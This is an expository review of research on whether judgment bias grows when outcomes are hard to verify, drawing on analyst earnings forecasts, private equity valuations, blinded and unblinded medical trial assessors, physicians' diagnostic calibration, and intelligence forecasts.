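A decision tree repeatedly divides past cases into groups. In one example, the first split separates companies by whether their past earnings per share were above or below a threshold. If the tree stopped there, it would predict the average for each group, which was $0.06 a share for the lower group and $0.73 for the higher one. It then splits the lower group again by past earnings and the higher group by share price, and continues for up to seven levels. A single tree can easily fit chance patterns that don't hold in new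 data, so the method averages the predictions of 2,000 trees, each built from a different random 1% of the data.

The machine's inputs include past earnings, share prices, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the wider economy and the analysts' own forecasts. If analysts have recently been 10% too high for a certain type of company, the machine can use their forecasts and correct for the excess. It uses the previous year's data for most of its forecasts and the previous two years' data for the two-year ones. Its average errors were at most 2.7 cents a share and statistically indistinguishable from zero at all five horizons, so the researchers treated it as unbiased. They could then estimate an analyst's bias before the results were out from the gap between the analyst's forecast and the machine's.

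Measured this way, analysts' optimism was greater for small companies and for those with volatile share prices. Grinblatt, Jostova and Philipov (2023), in *Analyst Bias and Mispricing*, found that predicted analyst bias also helps predict share returns, especially for companies that are hard to value. Both findings fit the claim, but small and volatile companies differ from large, stable ones in other ways, including how many analysts cover them and how often they suffer sudden losses. It is therefore hard to attribute the difference to verification alone.

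Later research has also cast doubt on the benchmark. Van Binsbergen and colleagues reported that betting against the analysts' estimated biases would have earned 1.54% a month more than standard models of risk could explain. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) traced this profit to look-ahead bias, which occurs when a test lets a forecaster use information that was not yet available. When the researchers removed this bias, the profit disappeared. They also found that simpler linear models forecast just as accurately, contrary to the original study.

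Zhang and colleagues' criticism undermines the claim that investors could have used the machine to profit from analysts' mistakes. It does not affect the finding that analysts are more optimistic the further ahead they forecast, because the table above compares their forecasts with actual earnings and does not use the machine. The results on small companies and new share sales are less secure than the table because they depend on the machine's forecasts, but the criticism of the trading profits does not by itself overturn them.

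A second problem is that predictable errors need not come from human bias. Researchers often test forecasts for overreaction, meaning that they rise too far after good news and fall too far after bad news, and take it as a sign of such bias. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) shows that forecasts from well-designed machine-learning models had almost no bias one year ahead but overreacted strongly two years ahead. It attributes this to noisy data and to regularisation, which good forecasting methods use to restrain a model so that it does not fit chance patterns. Regularisation makes forecasts more accurate overall but leaves errors that fail the standard tests. Analysts with technical training also shifted sharply towards overreaction after about 2013, when machine learning became more common in the industry.

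So an overreaction that grows with the horizon doesn't necessarily mean that people are reasoning badly. But this doesn't explain the analysts' optimism, because overreaction makes some forecasts too high and others too low, whereas the analysts' two-year forecasts were 28% too high on average.

Human analysts can also outperform a machine on some of the hardest companies to value. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (2021), an AI analyst predicted share returns better than most human analysts, and did best when information was plentiful and transparent. Human analysts did better than the AI when the job required knowledge of institutions, for example when a company was in financial distress or owned mostly intangible assets such as patents and brands. The comparison measures accuracy, though, not bias.

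### Values that managers set themselves

Unlike analysts, who judge other people's companies, private equity managers report the value of their own investments. A fund collects money from investors, buys companies that do not trade on a stock exchange, and sells them some years later. Until the sale there is no market price, so the managers estimate the value. They have a reason to estimate high when they are about to ask investors for money for their next fund.

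Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019), in *Do private equity funds manipulate reported returns?*, studied a large set of buyout and venture capital funds. They found that some managers whose funds were doing badly inflated their reported returns while raising money. The best-performing funds appeared to report values that were too low. A manager with a good record can raise money without exaggerating, and a cautious valuation reduces the risk of reporting a loss later.

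Managers who inflated their returns were less likely to raise another fund, which Brown and colleagues interpret as a sign that investors could detect the exaggeration. Weak managers would have had trouble raising money anyway, so this is not proof by itself. But NBER's *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, a summary of the research, separates performance from valuation. Good performance improved the odds of raising a new fund, while aggressive valuations were associated with lower odds. The researchers write that, on average, exaggeration "has not been a winning strategy". Most investors in these funds are large institutions, and a private saver given the same figures might be easier to fool.

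Managers can also smooth their valuations. Suppose the true value of a fund's holdings falls from $100 million to $80 million in one quarter and stays there, but the manager closes only half the remaining gap each quarter. The manager reports $90 million, then $85 million, then $82.5 million. Smoothing makes reported values too high after a fall and too low after a rise. These errors may cancel out over a full cycle, so smoothing need not bias the average valuation, although it makes the fund look safer than it is.

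Brown and colleagues' evidence supports the idea that ambiguity lets people give the answer they want. All the funds held assets that were hard to value, but struggling managers overstated their valuations while successful ones understated theirs. The average valuation across all funds could therefore show hardly any bias, even if many managers were distorting their figures.

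## What does medicine show?

Private equity managers who need to raise money may overstate what their funds are worth, but nobody knows what the same managers would have reported with nothing to gain. Medical researchers can make a similar comparison by having two people judge the same patient when only one of them knows which treatment the patient received. The researchers can then estimate how much that knowledge shifts the judgment, even when the right answer is uncertain.

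### Rating the same patients twice

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a new treatment and which get a comparison, such as a placebo or usual care. Recording a death requires no interpretation, but it can be hard to say whether an ulcer has healed or chest pain has improved, and an assessor who hopes the new treatment works may decide close calls in its favour. Many researchers therefore blind their assessors, so that they don't know which treatment each patient received. In a few trials, blinded and unblinded assessors have both rated the same outcome in the same patients. These trials are the cleanest test of this bias, because differences between the two sets of ratings cannot come from some patients being sicker than others.

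Suppose 100 patients with leg ulcers get a new dressing and 100 get the usual one. Blinded assessors find 40 unhealed ulcers with the new dressing and 50 with the usual one. The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes, which is 40/60 = 0.67 for the new dressing and 50/50 = 1 for the usual one. The odds ratio is therefore 0.67/1 = 0.67, and a ratio below 1 favours the new dressing.

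Unblinded assessors look at the same ulcers and count 30 failures with the new dressing and 50 with the usual one, so their odds ratio is (30/70) ÷ (50/50) = 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios is 0.43 ÷ 0.67 = 0.64, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%. The new dressing seems to them to heal 20 more ulcers per hundred than the usual one, instead of 10.

Only ten failures out of 200 patients separate the two results, but the assessors may have disagreed about many more patients than that.

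| | New dressing | Usual dressing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures according to blinded assessors | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, healed according to unblinded assessors | 19 | 8 |
| Failures according to unblinded assessors only | 9 | 8 |
| Failures according to unblinded assessors | 30 | 50 |

The assessors agree about 156 patients (78%) and disagree about the other 44. Most of the disagreements cancel out. They cancel completely for the usual dressing, but for the new one they leave a net ten fewer failures, which account for the whole bias.

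### How much unblinded assessors exaggerate

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) found much the same in 21 real trials with 4,391 patients, where each outcome had two possible results, such as healed or not healed. The average ratio of odds ratios was 0.64. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed about a median of 78% of patients. But reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias from a trial.

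High agreement is therefore poor evidence that assessors are unbiased, since assessors who hope for the same result will also agree with one another. The assessors in the example agreed about nearly four patients in five, which might lead someone to conclude that blinding was unnecessary. Rating scales pose the same problem. In one set of trials that used them, the largest bias occurred with a scale on which independent raters had agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement).

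Unlike the assessors in the example, the real assessors were lenient towards everyone. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients who got the comparison treatment, and 35% fewer among those who got the new treatment. Equal leniency towards both groups would have affected the comparison between treatments much less.

In a multiple sclerosis trial by Noseworthy and colleagues, unblinded neurologists found a statistically significant benefit from plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces the liquid part of the blood, while blinded neurologists did not. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81 for this trial. Reclassifying only two of its 140 patients would have brought the ratio to 1, meaning no difference between the unblinded and blinded estimates. They warn that this much-cited result appeared at only some of the examinations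 and for only one of the trial's two treatments.

The average of 36% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 57%. Individual trials ranged from a very large exaggeration to a large bias in the opposite direction. In the 12 trials where researchers could match the two ratings patient by patient, the average exaggeration was 24%. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct the results of other trials, because assessors may be neutral in one trial and strongly committed in another.

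For outcomes on a rating scale, such as the severity of an illness, researchers measure the bias in standard deviations. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, reports a bias of 0.23 standard deviations in favour of the new treatment. This estimate came from 16 trials with 2,854 patients, in which blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34. The unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the effect by 68%, with a very wide interval of 14% to 230%. The percentage depends on how well the treatments work. A bias of 0.23 would exaggerate a large effect of 0.8 by 29%, but would more than double a small effect of 0.2.

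Researchers have since enlarged the collection to 66 trials with 9,451 patients by searching for studies up to 2024 and including some that also randomised which patients had a blinded assessor. The 43 trials with usable results gave a ratio of odds ratios of 0.71, an average exaggeration of 29% (interval 8% to 45%). In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three earlier reviews of comparisons within trials and found a smaller exaggeration of 14% (ratio 0.86), based on evidence they rated as moderately certain. All these averages favour the new treatment, but it is unclear whether the typical exaggeration is nearer 15% or 35%.

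### When assessors trust the old treatment

Assessors who know the treatment do not always favour the new one. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014) studied trials that measured how soon something happened, such as a bone healing or an eye infection getting worse. These trials use hazard ratios, which compare how fast events occur in the two groups. As with odds ratios, one can divide the unblinded ratio by the blinded one. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard one, a placebo or no treatment, the result was 0.73, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 27%.

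Four other trials, in patients with an infection of the retina, compared a new oral form of a drug with the older intravenous form. The ratio was 1.33, which means the unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous form. Doctors may have trusted it more, and so been quicker to notice the disease progressing in patients who took the drug by mouth. The interval runs from 0.98 to 1.82, so the reversal could be due to chance.

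All eleven trials together give a ratio of 0.88, with an interval that includes 1. The assessors seem to have been biased in both groups of trials, but the combined figure alone could suggest that blinding hardly matters. As with private equity valuations, an average across many settings can miss large biases that point in opposite directions.

If assessors lean towards the result they want, those with more at stake should lean further. The evidence on this is mixed. In the enlarged collection of trials, the exaggeration averaged 43% in industry-funded trials, compared with 29% overall. But the reviewers also used unblinded assessors' involvement in the trial as a rough measure of personal preference, and neither that collection nor the 2012 review showed a clear link between involvement and the size of the bias.

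### Subjective and objective outcomes

Judging whether a patient is alive leaves no room for interpretation, judging whether an X-ray shows a healed fracture leaves some, and rating a patient's general improvement leaves a great deal. If bias grows as outcomes get harder to verify, unblinded assessors should exaggerate treatment effects most when the outcome is most subjective.

Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials*, found this pattern by comparing unblinded with blinded trials within 146 meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of several trials on the same question. For subjective outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.75, so the unblinded trials exaggerated the effect by 25%. For objective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, or almost no difference.

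Later and often more careful studies have not consistently found this contrast. *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017) found a ratio of 0.83 for both subjective outcomes and deaths. Wishful thinking by assessors cannot explain a difference in deaths. Staff who knew the treatment may have cared for the two groups differently, or the unblinded trials may have had other weaknesses. Whatever caused the gap for deaths could also have caused part of the gap for subjective outcomes.

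The strongest contrary evidence comes from the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), which covered 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. Earlier studies had often relied on the label "double blind", which does not make clear who was unaware of the treatment. Moustgaard and colleagues instead classified the blinding of patients, health care staff and assessors separately, and wrote to some of the trial researchers when a publication was unclear. They found no effect of blinding on average for any group. For assessors of subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01. It was 0.94 for the least subjective of these outcomes, 1.05 for the middle group and 1.10 for the most subjective. This is the reverse of the expected order, but the intervals are wide enough to fit almost any pattern.

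*Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a similar result for side effects and finds no sign that blinding the assessors mattered for either type of outcome.

| Comparison between trials | Who was unblinded | Subjective outcomes | Objective outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | Anyone | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| Savović and colleagues | Anyone | 0.83 | 0.83 for deaths, 0.94 for others |
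| Moustgaard and colleagues | Assessors | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* | Assessors | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The smaller pieces of evidence are mixed. *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Health* found no notable difference for either type of outcome. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 such studies, found that a lack of double blinding was associated with significantly larger effects in five of 15 analyses of binary outcomes, but in four of the five that looked at subjective outcomes. Counting significant results ignores the size of the studies, and the pattern did not appear on rating scales.

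Trials with two sets of ratings might answer the question, but hardly any of them cover objective outcomes. In the 2012 review, the average exaggeration was 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and 7% for moderately subjective ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but only five trials had moderately subjective outcomes, and the link between bias and subjectivity was not statistically significant. Nor was it significant in the enlarged collection, where 30 of the 43 trials had highly subjective outcomes. Comparing very subjective outcomes with slightly less subjective ones could easily miss a difference that would be obvious if the trials also included objective outcomes such as blood tests and deaths.

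Savović and colleagues found that the results of unblinded trials varied more from one trial to the next when outcomes were subjective than when they were objective, such as deaths. This may help to explain the conflicting averages. Subjective outcomes may give assessors room to lean towards whichever treatment they prefer. If so, the bias in a typical trial could grow with subjectivity even if the average across all trials did not.

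### How both kinds of comparison could be right

Trials with unblinded assessors also differ from blinded trials in other ways. Suppose a drug has an odds ratio of 0.6 in closely supervised trials and 0.8 under everyday conditions, where more patients skip doses. The supervised trials use blinded assessors. The everyday trials use unblinded assessors, who exaggerate the drug's benefit and lower the odds ratio by 25%, to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Both sets of trials report 0.6, so the ratio between them is 1, as if blinding made no difference. If the everyday trials had used both blinded and unblinded assessors, comparing the two within those trials would have given a ratio of 0.75.

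Moustgaard and colleagues raise this possibility but do not think it is the most likely one. In their data, trials with unblinded assessors were also worse at preventing staff from foreseeing which treatment the next patient would get. Such weaknesses usually make a treatment look better, so they should have made the unblinded assessors look more biased than they were. Adjusting for several such weaknesses, one at a time, barely changed the result.

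Other problems could have hidden a real effect. If the researchers wrongly classified some trials as blinded or unblinded, the two groups would look more alike than they were. The study also left out questions on which every trial used blinding, and trials may have done so because the risk of bias was obvious. And reviewers may be more willing to combine blinded and unblinded trials when the results look similar, which would tilt the sample toward cases where blinding mattered least.

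The two kinds of evidence may also conflict less than their averages suggest. Moustgaard and colleagues' interval for assessors, 0.86 to 1.18, just includes the 0.86 that Pitre and colleagues found within trials. Pitre and colleagues also report a ratio of 0.82 from comparisons between trials, which rose to 1.04 when they used only adjusted results. But the 1.04 comes from a single study with the same number of meta-analyses (46) and trials (397) as Moustgaard and colleagues' analysis, so it does not seem to be independent confirmation.

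Comparisons within trials also have weaknesses. Few researchers use two sets of assessors, and those who do may expect a bias. In the 2012 review, though, the four trials whose reports focused on this bias showed less of it than the others. A more serious weakness is that the two sets of assessors worked differently in 16 of the 21 trials. For example, a nurse might inspect a wound directly while a blinded assessor saw only a photograph. If photographs are harder to judge, the blinded ratings will contain more noise, and noise in a binary outcome makes a treatment look less effective.

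The leg ulcer example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the unblinded assessors were right about every patient, with 30 failures in the new dressing group and 50 in the other, and the blinded assessors misread one photograph in ten at random. The blinded assessors would miss three of the 30 failures in the new dressing group and wrongly add seven of the 70 successes, and so count 34 failures. They would still count 50 in the other group, because the mistakes there would cancel out. The blinded odds ratio would be 0.52 instead of 0.43, and the ratio of odds ratios would be 0.83 without anyone being biased. Mistakes at this rate could account for part of the average of 0.64, but not most of it. In the five trials where both sets of assessors used the same procedure, the ratio was 0.72, though with so few trials the interval includes 1.

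On balance, comparisons within trials are better evidence that unblinded assessors are biased than comparisons between trials, because the blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. Neither kind of comparison has established that the bias grows steadily as outcomes become more subjective. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that blinding assessors takes little effort compared with running a trial, so it is worth doing even if the typical bias is small. People who evaluate AI systems can use the same precaution.

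### Doctors beside weather forecasters

Blinded trials test what happens when an outcome is open to interpretation, but they cannot show what happens when people learn the outcome late or never, a common problem in diagnosis. Plous's textbook chapter *Overconfidence* compares the calibration of physicians who diagnosed pneumonia with that of weather forecasters who predicted rain. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, while the physicians were far too sure that their patients had pneumonia.

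The data on physicians come from a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, reprinted in 2009 as *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. Second-hand accounts differ slightly on how far doctors overestimate pneumonia. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* reports that only about 15% of patients whose doctors gave them a 90% chance of pneumonia had it. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* reports that 20% had it when doctors were 88% confident. In both accounts, the gap between doctors' confidence and the actual rate is around 70 percentage points.

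Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found, however, that the physicians recognised which symptoms were better signs of pneumonia and seemed to take correct account of how common the disease was. The physicians could therefore be fairly good at telling which of two patients was more likely to have pneumonia, while giving both much too high a probability.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond pneumonia. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written descriptions of patients and asked them to estimate the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of experts worked out the correct ranges from published research.

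| Condition | Before the test: median estimate | Before the test: evidence | After a positive test: median estimate | After a positive test: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

The median estimate was too high in every case, as a bias would produce. Most of the error was present before the test. For pneumonia and urinary infection, participants adjusted their estimates by roughly the right amount when they saw a result, but their starting estimates were much too high. The patients were imaginary, so the benchmark depends on how well the published research fits their descriptions. Even so, a small mismatch would not explain the 5% estimate for breast cancer, which is at least 16 times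 the benchmark.

Some of the errors have little to do with missing feedback. Morgan and colleagues also asked about a test for a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive, as do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or about 2%, but the median answer was 95%. Answering correctly doesn't require following up patients, because the question contains all the necessary information.

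### What doctors learn from their patients

Fully trained doctors should do better than beginners if experience teaches them how common diseases are. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, the median resident (a doctor still in specialist training) had practiced for 1.5 years, and the median for everyone else was 11 years. Fully trained doctors gave lower estimates than residents of the chance of disease before testing for three of the four conditions, such as 2% instead of 5% for breast cancer, but a higher one for pneumonia, 85% instead of 80%. Their estimate of 5% for poor blood supply to the heart was just above what the evidence supported, but their other three were far too high. Years of practice seem to have removed only part of the bias, though the survey compared different people rather than following the same people through their careers.

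One reason may be that doctors seldom find out how accurate they were. In *Bold and Wrong*, Ashley Meyer, who studies diagnostic errors, contrasts doctors with weather forecasters and says clinicians get no feedback "that we know of" on their diagnostic performance. This is her impression, and she gives no figures on how often doctors learn a final diagnosis.

Treatment can also make the feedback ambiguous. Almost all of Morgan and colleagues' participants would prescribe antibiotics for the patient with suspected pneumonia if the X-ray was positive, and 73% would do so even if it was negative. The experts put the chance of pneumonia after a negative X-ray at only 10–19%, so many of the treated patients would have something else, such as a viral infection that clears up by itself. When these patients recovered, they would look to the doctor like pneumonia patients cured by antibiotics, so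 a doctor who treats nearly everyone will see few cases that reveal an overestimate.

Doctors often wait longer to learn whether a prognosis was right. The German researchers who followed coma patients waited a year to check their condition, and by then the doctors who made the early predictions may no longer have been in contact with the patients. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome, they never learn whether the patient would have recovered. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so forecasters can still check it against what happens.

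More information about a patient does not make up for missing outcomes. Plous describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students a case history in four parts and asked the same multiple-choice questions after each part. After the first, they got 26% of the answers right and were 33% confident on average. Their confidence rose with each new part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and by the end more than 90% were overconfident. The psychologists did no better than the undergraduates.

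Plous also notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who get regular feedback as weather forecasters do, show little or no overconfidence. But these groups differ from doctors in more than feedback. Forecasters and oddsmakers state probabilities every working day, whereas Morgan and colleagues concluded that many practitioners are not used to thinking in probabilities at all. Doctors may also have reasons to give high estimates. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does much less harm, and a doctor who has decided to treat may express that decision as a high probability. Better feedback would correct a mistaken belief about how common pneumonia is, but it might not change an estimate that reflects a decision to treat.

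## What does intelligence analysis show?

Intelligence analysts, who advise governments on what other states are doing or planning, often get less feedback than doctors, who can at least see whether a patient gets better. If bias grows as outcomes get harder to verify, we would expect analysts to be badly biased, but the evidence is mixed. National security officials in a survey were far too confident in their judgments, while Canadian analysts writing real reports were not confident enough.

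### Why analysts seldom find out

Wars, coups and nuclear tests are rare, so analysts see few outcomes of any one kind, and a single outcome gives little evidence about the quality of a forecast. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, imagines a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a long series of similar battles could show which.

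Analysts also tend to word their judgments vaguely. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American planners put the chance of success at about 30%. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds. Such wording also makes it hard to learn from the outcome, because a "fair chance" fits both success and failure.

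Much of the record is secret, and Mandel and Irwin (2021) write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Friedman writes that American agencies have traditionally resisted proposals to do so, arguing that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose analysts see a 90% chance that a country will invade its neighbour, and their government sends troops to the border in response. If no invasion follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the troops may have deterred it. Experts often interpret such unclear outcomes in their own favour. Friedman cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts take full credit for judgments that look wise afterwards and explain away their failures.

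### What officials thought they knew

Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials attending four military colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and about a quarter were civilians. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 estimates in total.

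When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident. Some officials answered in words instead of percentages, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time, so the use of percentages did not cause the overconfidence.

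The officials knew something about the subject, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. If 57% of the statements rated at 90% are true, those answers have an average Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) of 0.35, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials would have done better by answering 50% to everything.

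The officials were also biased towards believing the statements they were shown. Statements they rated at 90% came true 33 percentage points less often than they expected, while statements they rated at 10% came true 22 points more often. This could reflect how Friedman chose the statements, so he ran an experiment. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to at most 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% on 244 of them.

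This test reveals a bias without anyone having to know the right answer, so agencies could use it on questions they may never resolve. It also suggests how the wording of a question can mislead an agency. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman argues that asking only how likely Iraq was to be building nuclear weapons may have made the mistake worse, and that weighing several possible uses for the tubes could have countered it.

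Professional experience did little to protect the officials from bias. Friedman compared them with 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one group of officials, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world politics.

| Stated probability | True for officials | True for people recruited online | True for tournament forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
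| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The tournament's forecasters answered different questions, which may have been easier. The comparison with the public is fairer and shows no sign that a career in national security makes people much better calibrated. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman has found similar biases among students and financial professionals.

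### Present facts and forecasts

Most of the questions were about present facts, which Friedman could check at once, but 2,546 of the assessments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Officials received feedback on their own biases after the survey. If bias depends on how easily someone can check the answer, officials should have been much better calibrated about the present than about the future.

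They were clearly overconfident on both sets of questions. Friedman describes the overall pattern as similar but says overconfidence and the lean towards false positives were "even more pronounced" in the forecasts. That difference fits the claim. However, he could not make the two sets of questions equally difficult, and he warns against drawing causal conclusions from the difference.

The severe overconfidence about present facts is more of a problem for the claim, because it shows that people are not necessarily careful just because a question has a quick, clear answer. But the claim is mainly about what judges have learned from past outcomes, and the officials brought the same habits to both sets of questions. In their jobs, estimates about the present can be as hard to check as forecasts. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, analysts had to estimate the chance that he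 was living there, and without the raid they might never have found out. Every group in the study told Friedman that feedback on their probability estimates was new to them. An official who had never learned what "90% sure" should feel like would be overconfident about both NATO's budget and a ceasefire.

The survey is also a weak test of whether the prospect of being proved wrong restrains people, because nobody's career depended on the answers. Officials also answered quickly, without the research and discussion that go into a real report, so the results measure intuition. Friedman argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and leaders sometimes rely on little else.

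### Two minutes of training

If the officials were overconfident because nobody had told them they were, telling them should help. Friedman tested this by randomly choosing 689 officials to read an explanation before the survey, while 643 others went straight to the questions. The explanation showed how overconfident earlier groups had been and said that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

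The trained officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the untrained officials (lower is better). The difference is a quarter of a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Even the trained officials would therefore have done better, on average, by answering 50% every time.

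Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. The training told officials which way people like them usually err, and they adjusted. It did not teach them about world affairs or help them recognise which of their beliefs were wrong. Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts. The same advice would also harm the judgment of anyone already too cautious. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that intelligence agencies warn analysts about overconfidence without first checking whether the analysts are overconfident.

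### Analysts who were not sure enough

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from real reports, made between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts in a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The finished reports used words such as "very unlikely", but internal versions gave each forecast a numerical probability. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened.

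In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability on the correct side of 50%. They were also well calibrated, and most of the remaining error came from underconfidence. On average, their confidence was about eight percentage points lower than their record justified. Mandel and Barnes calculated how far they would have had to move the forecasts away from 50% to match the outcomes best. With their formula, a probability f becomes

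fᵃ ÷ (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

and the best value of a was 2.2. A forecast of 75% becomes 92%, and one of 25% becomes 8%. This correction cut the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points, although it would probably work less well on forecasts that Mandel and Barnes had not used to choose it.

They also compared forecasts due within six months with those due later, up to about a year out. The longer wait made no clear difference to underconfidence. These delays are short compared with those in strategy or nuclear policy, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when feedback takes a decade.

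The forecasts that were hardest to verify are missing from these results. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had occurred. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they collected 3,622 forecasts but could score only 2,013, on which the analysts were again underconfident. They showed that the analysts would still have done much better than guesswork if the other 1,609 had counted as 50% guesses. But this cannot show whether the analysts were overconfident or underconfident on the unscored forecasts.

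### American estimates

American intelligence reports have a more mixed record. Miller (2022), in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 judgments about which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The judgments come from National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative American intelligence reports, written between 1957 and 1966. Early judgments were often wrong even when stated with certainty, but calibration then improved sharply.

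| Stated probability | True in 1957–58 | True in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35% of 17 judgments | 76% of 33 |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 100% | 43% of 14 | 94% of 31 |

The early mistakes were mostly false alarms about friendly countries such as Canada, Japan and Sweden. The judgments are not independent, since 40 of the 199 concern either Japan or West Germany. A change of mind about a few countries could therefore improve the figures a lot.

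Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their failures. They must have learned from something other than final outcomes, because most of the judgments looked up to ten years ahead and accuracy had already improved by 1960, before the 1957 judgments came due. Accuracy improved most for countries that the agencies had made intelligence targets in 1958. After Miller allowed for other differences, the share of correct judgments rose by about 70 percentage points for these countries and by a statistically unclear 14 points for the rest. The analysts had more room to improve on the targets, but the pattern fits the idea that better evidence about a country's current plans can correct a bias years before the outcome is known.

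Miller also considered other explanations for the improvement. President Kennedy made nuclear proliferation a higher priority, but he took office after the improvement. New spy satellites mostly watched other countries. The board that supervised the estimates lost five of its thirteen members between 1957 and 1958, but it had no further noticeable turnover before the larger jump in accuracy by 1960. The success may not extend to other subjects. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of the office behind these estimates, calls the office's overall predictive record "decidedly mixed".

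More recent American reports did worse. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between 2012 and 2014. The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Only a third of the events with an implied probability of 60% to 80% occurred. Across all bands, the implied probability averaged about 43%, using the midpoint of each 20-point band, but only about 18% of the events happened. As in Friedman's survey, the errors tended to be overestimates of how likely events were.

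Some of the apparent bias in the reports may come from the five readers who estimated probabilities from them. At least two readers gave an estimate on 83 questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found that the probabilities readers took from a report correlated strongly with what they had believed beforehand (0.52).

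### Why the results differ

Review before publication could explain why the Canadian analysts avoided overconfidence. Managers checked their drafts, and colleagues and other officials often commented, whereas Friedman's officials answered alone. But agreement among reviewers doesn't remove an error they all share. The American reports that Stastny and Lehner studied were also reviewed and represented the agreed view of analysts from several agencies, yet they still seem to have overestimated how likely events were.

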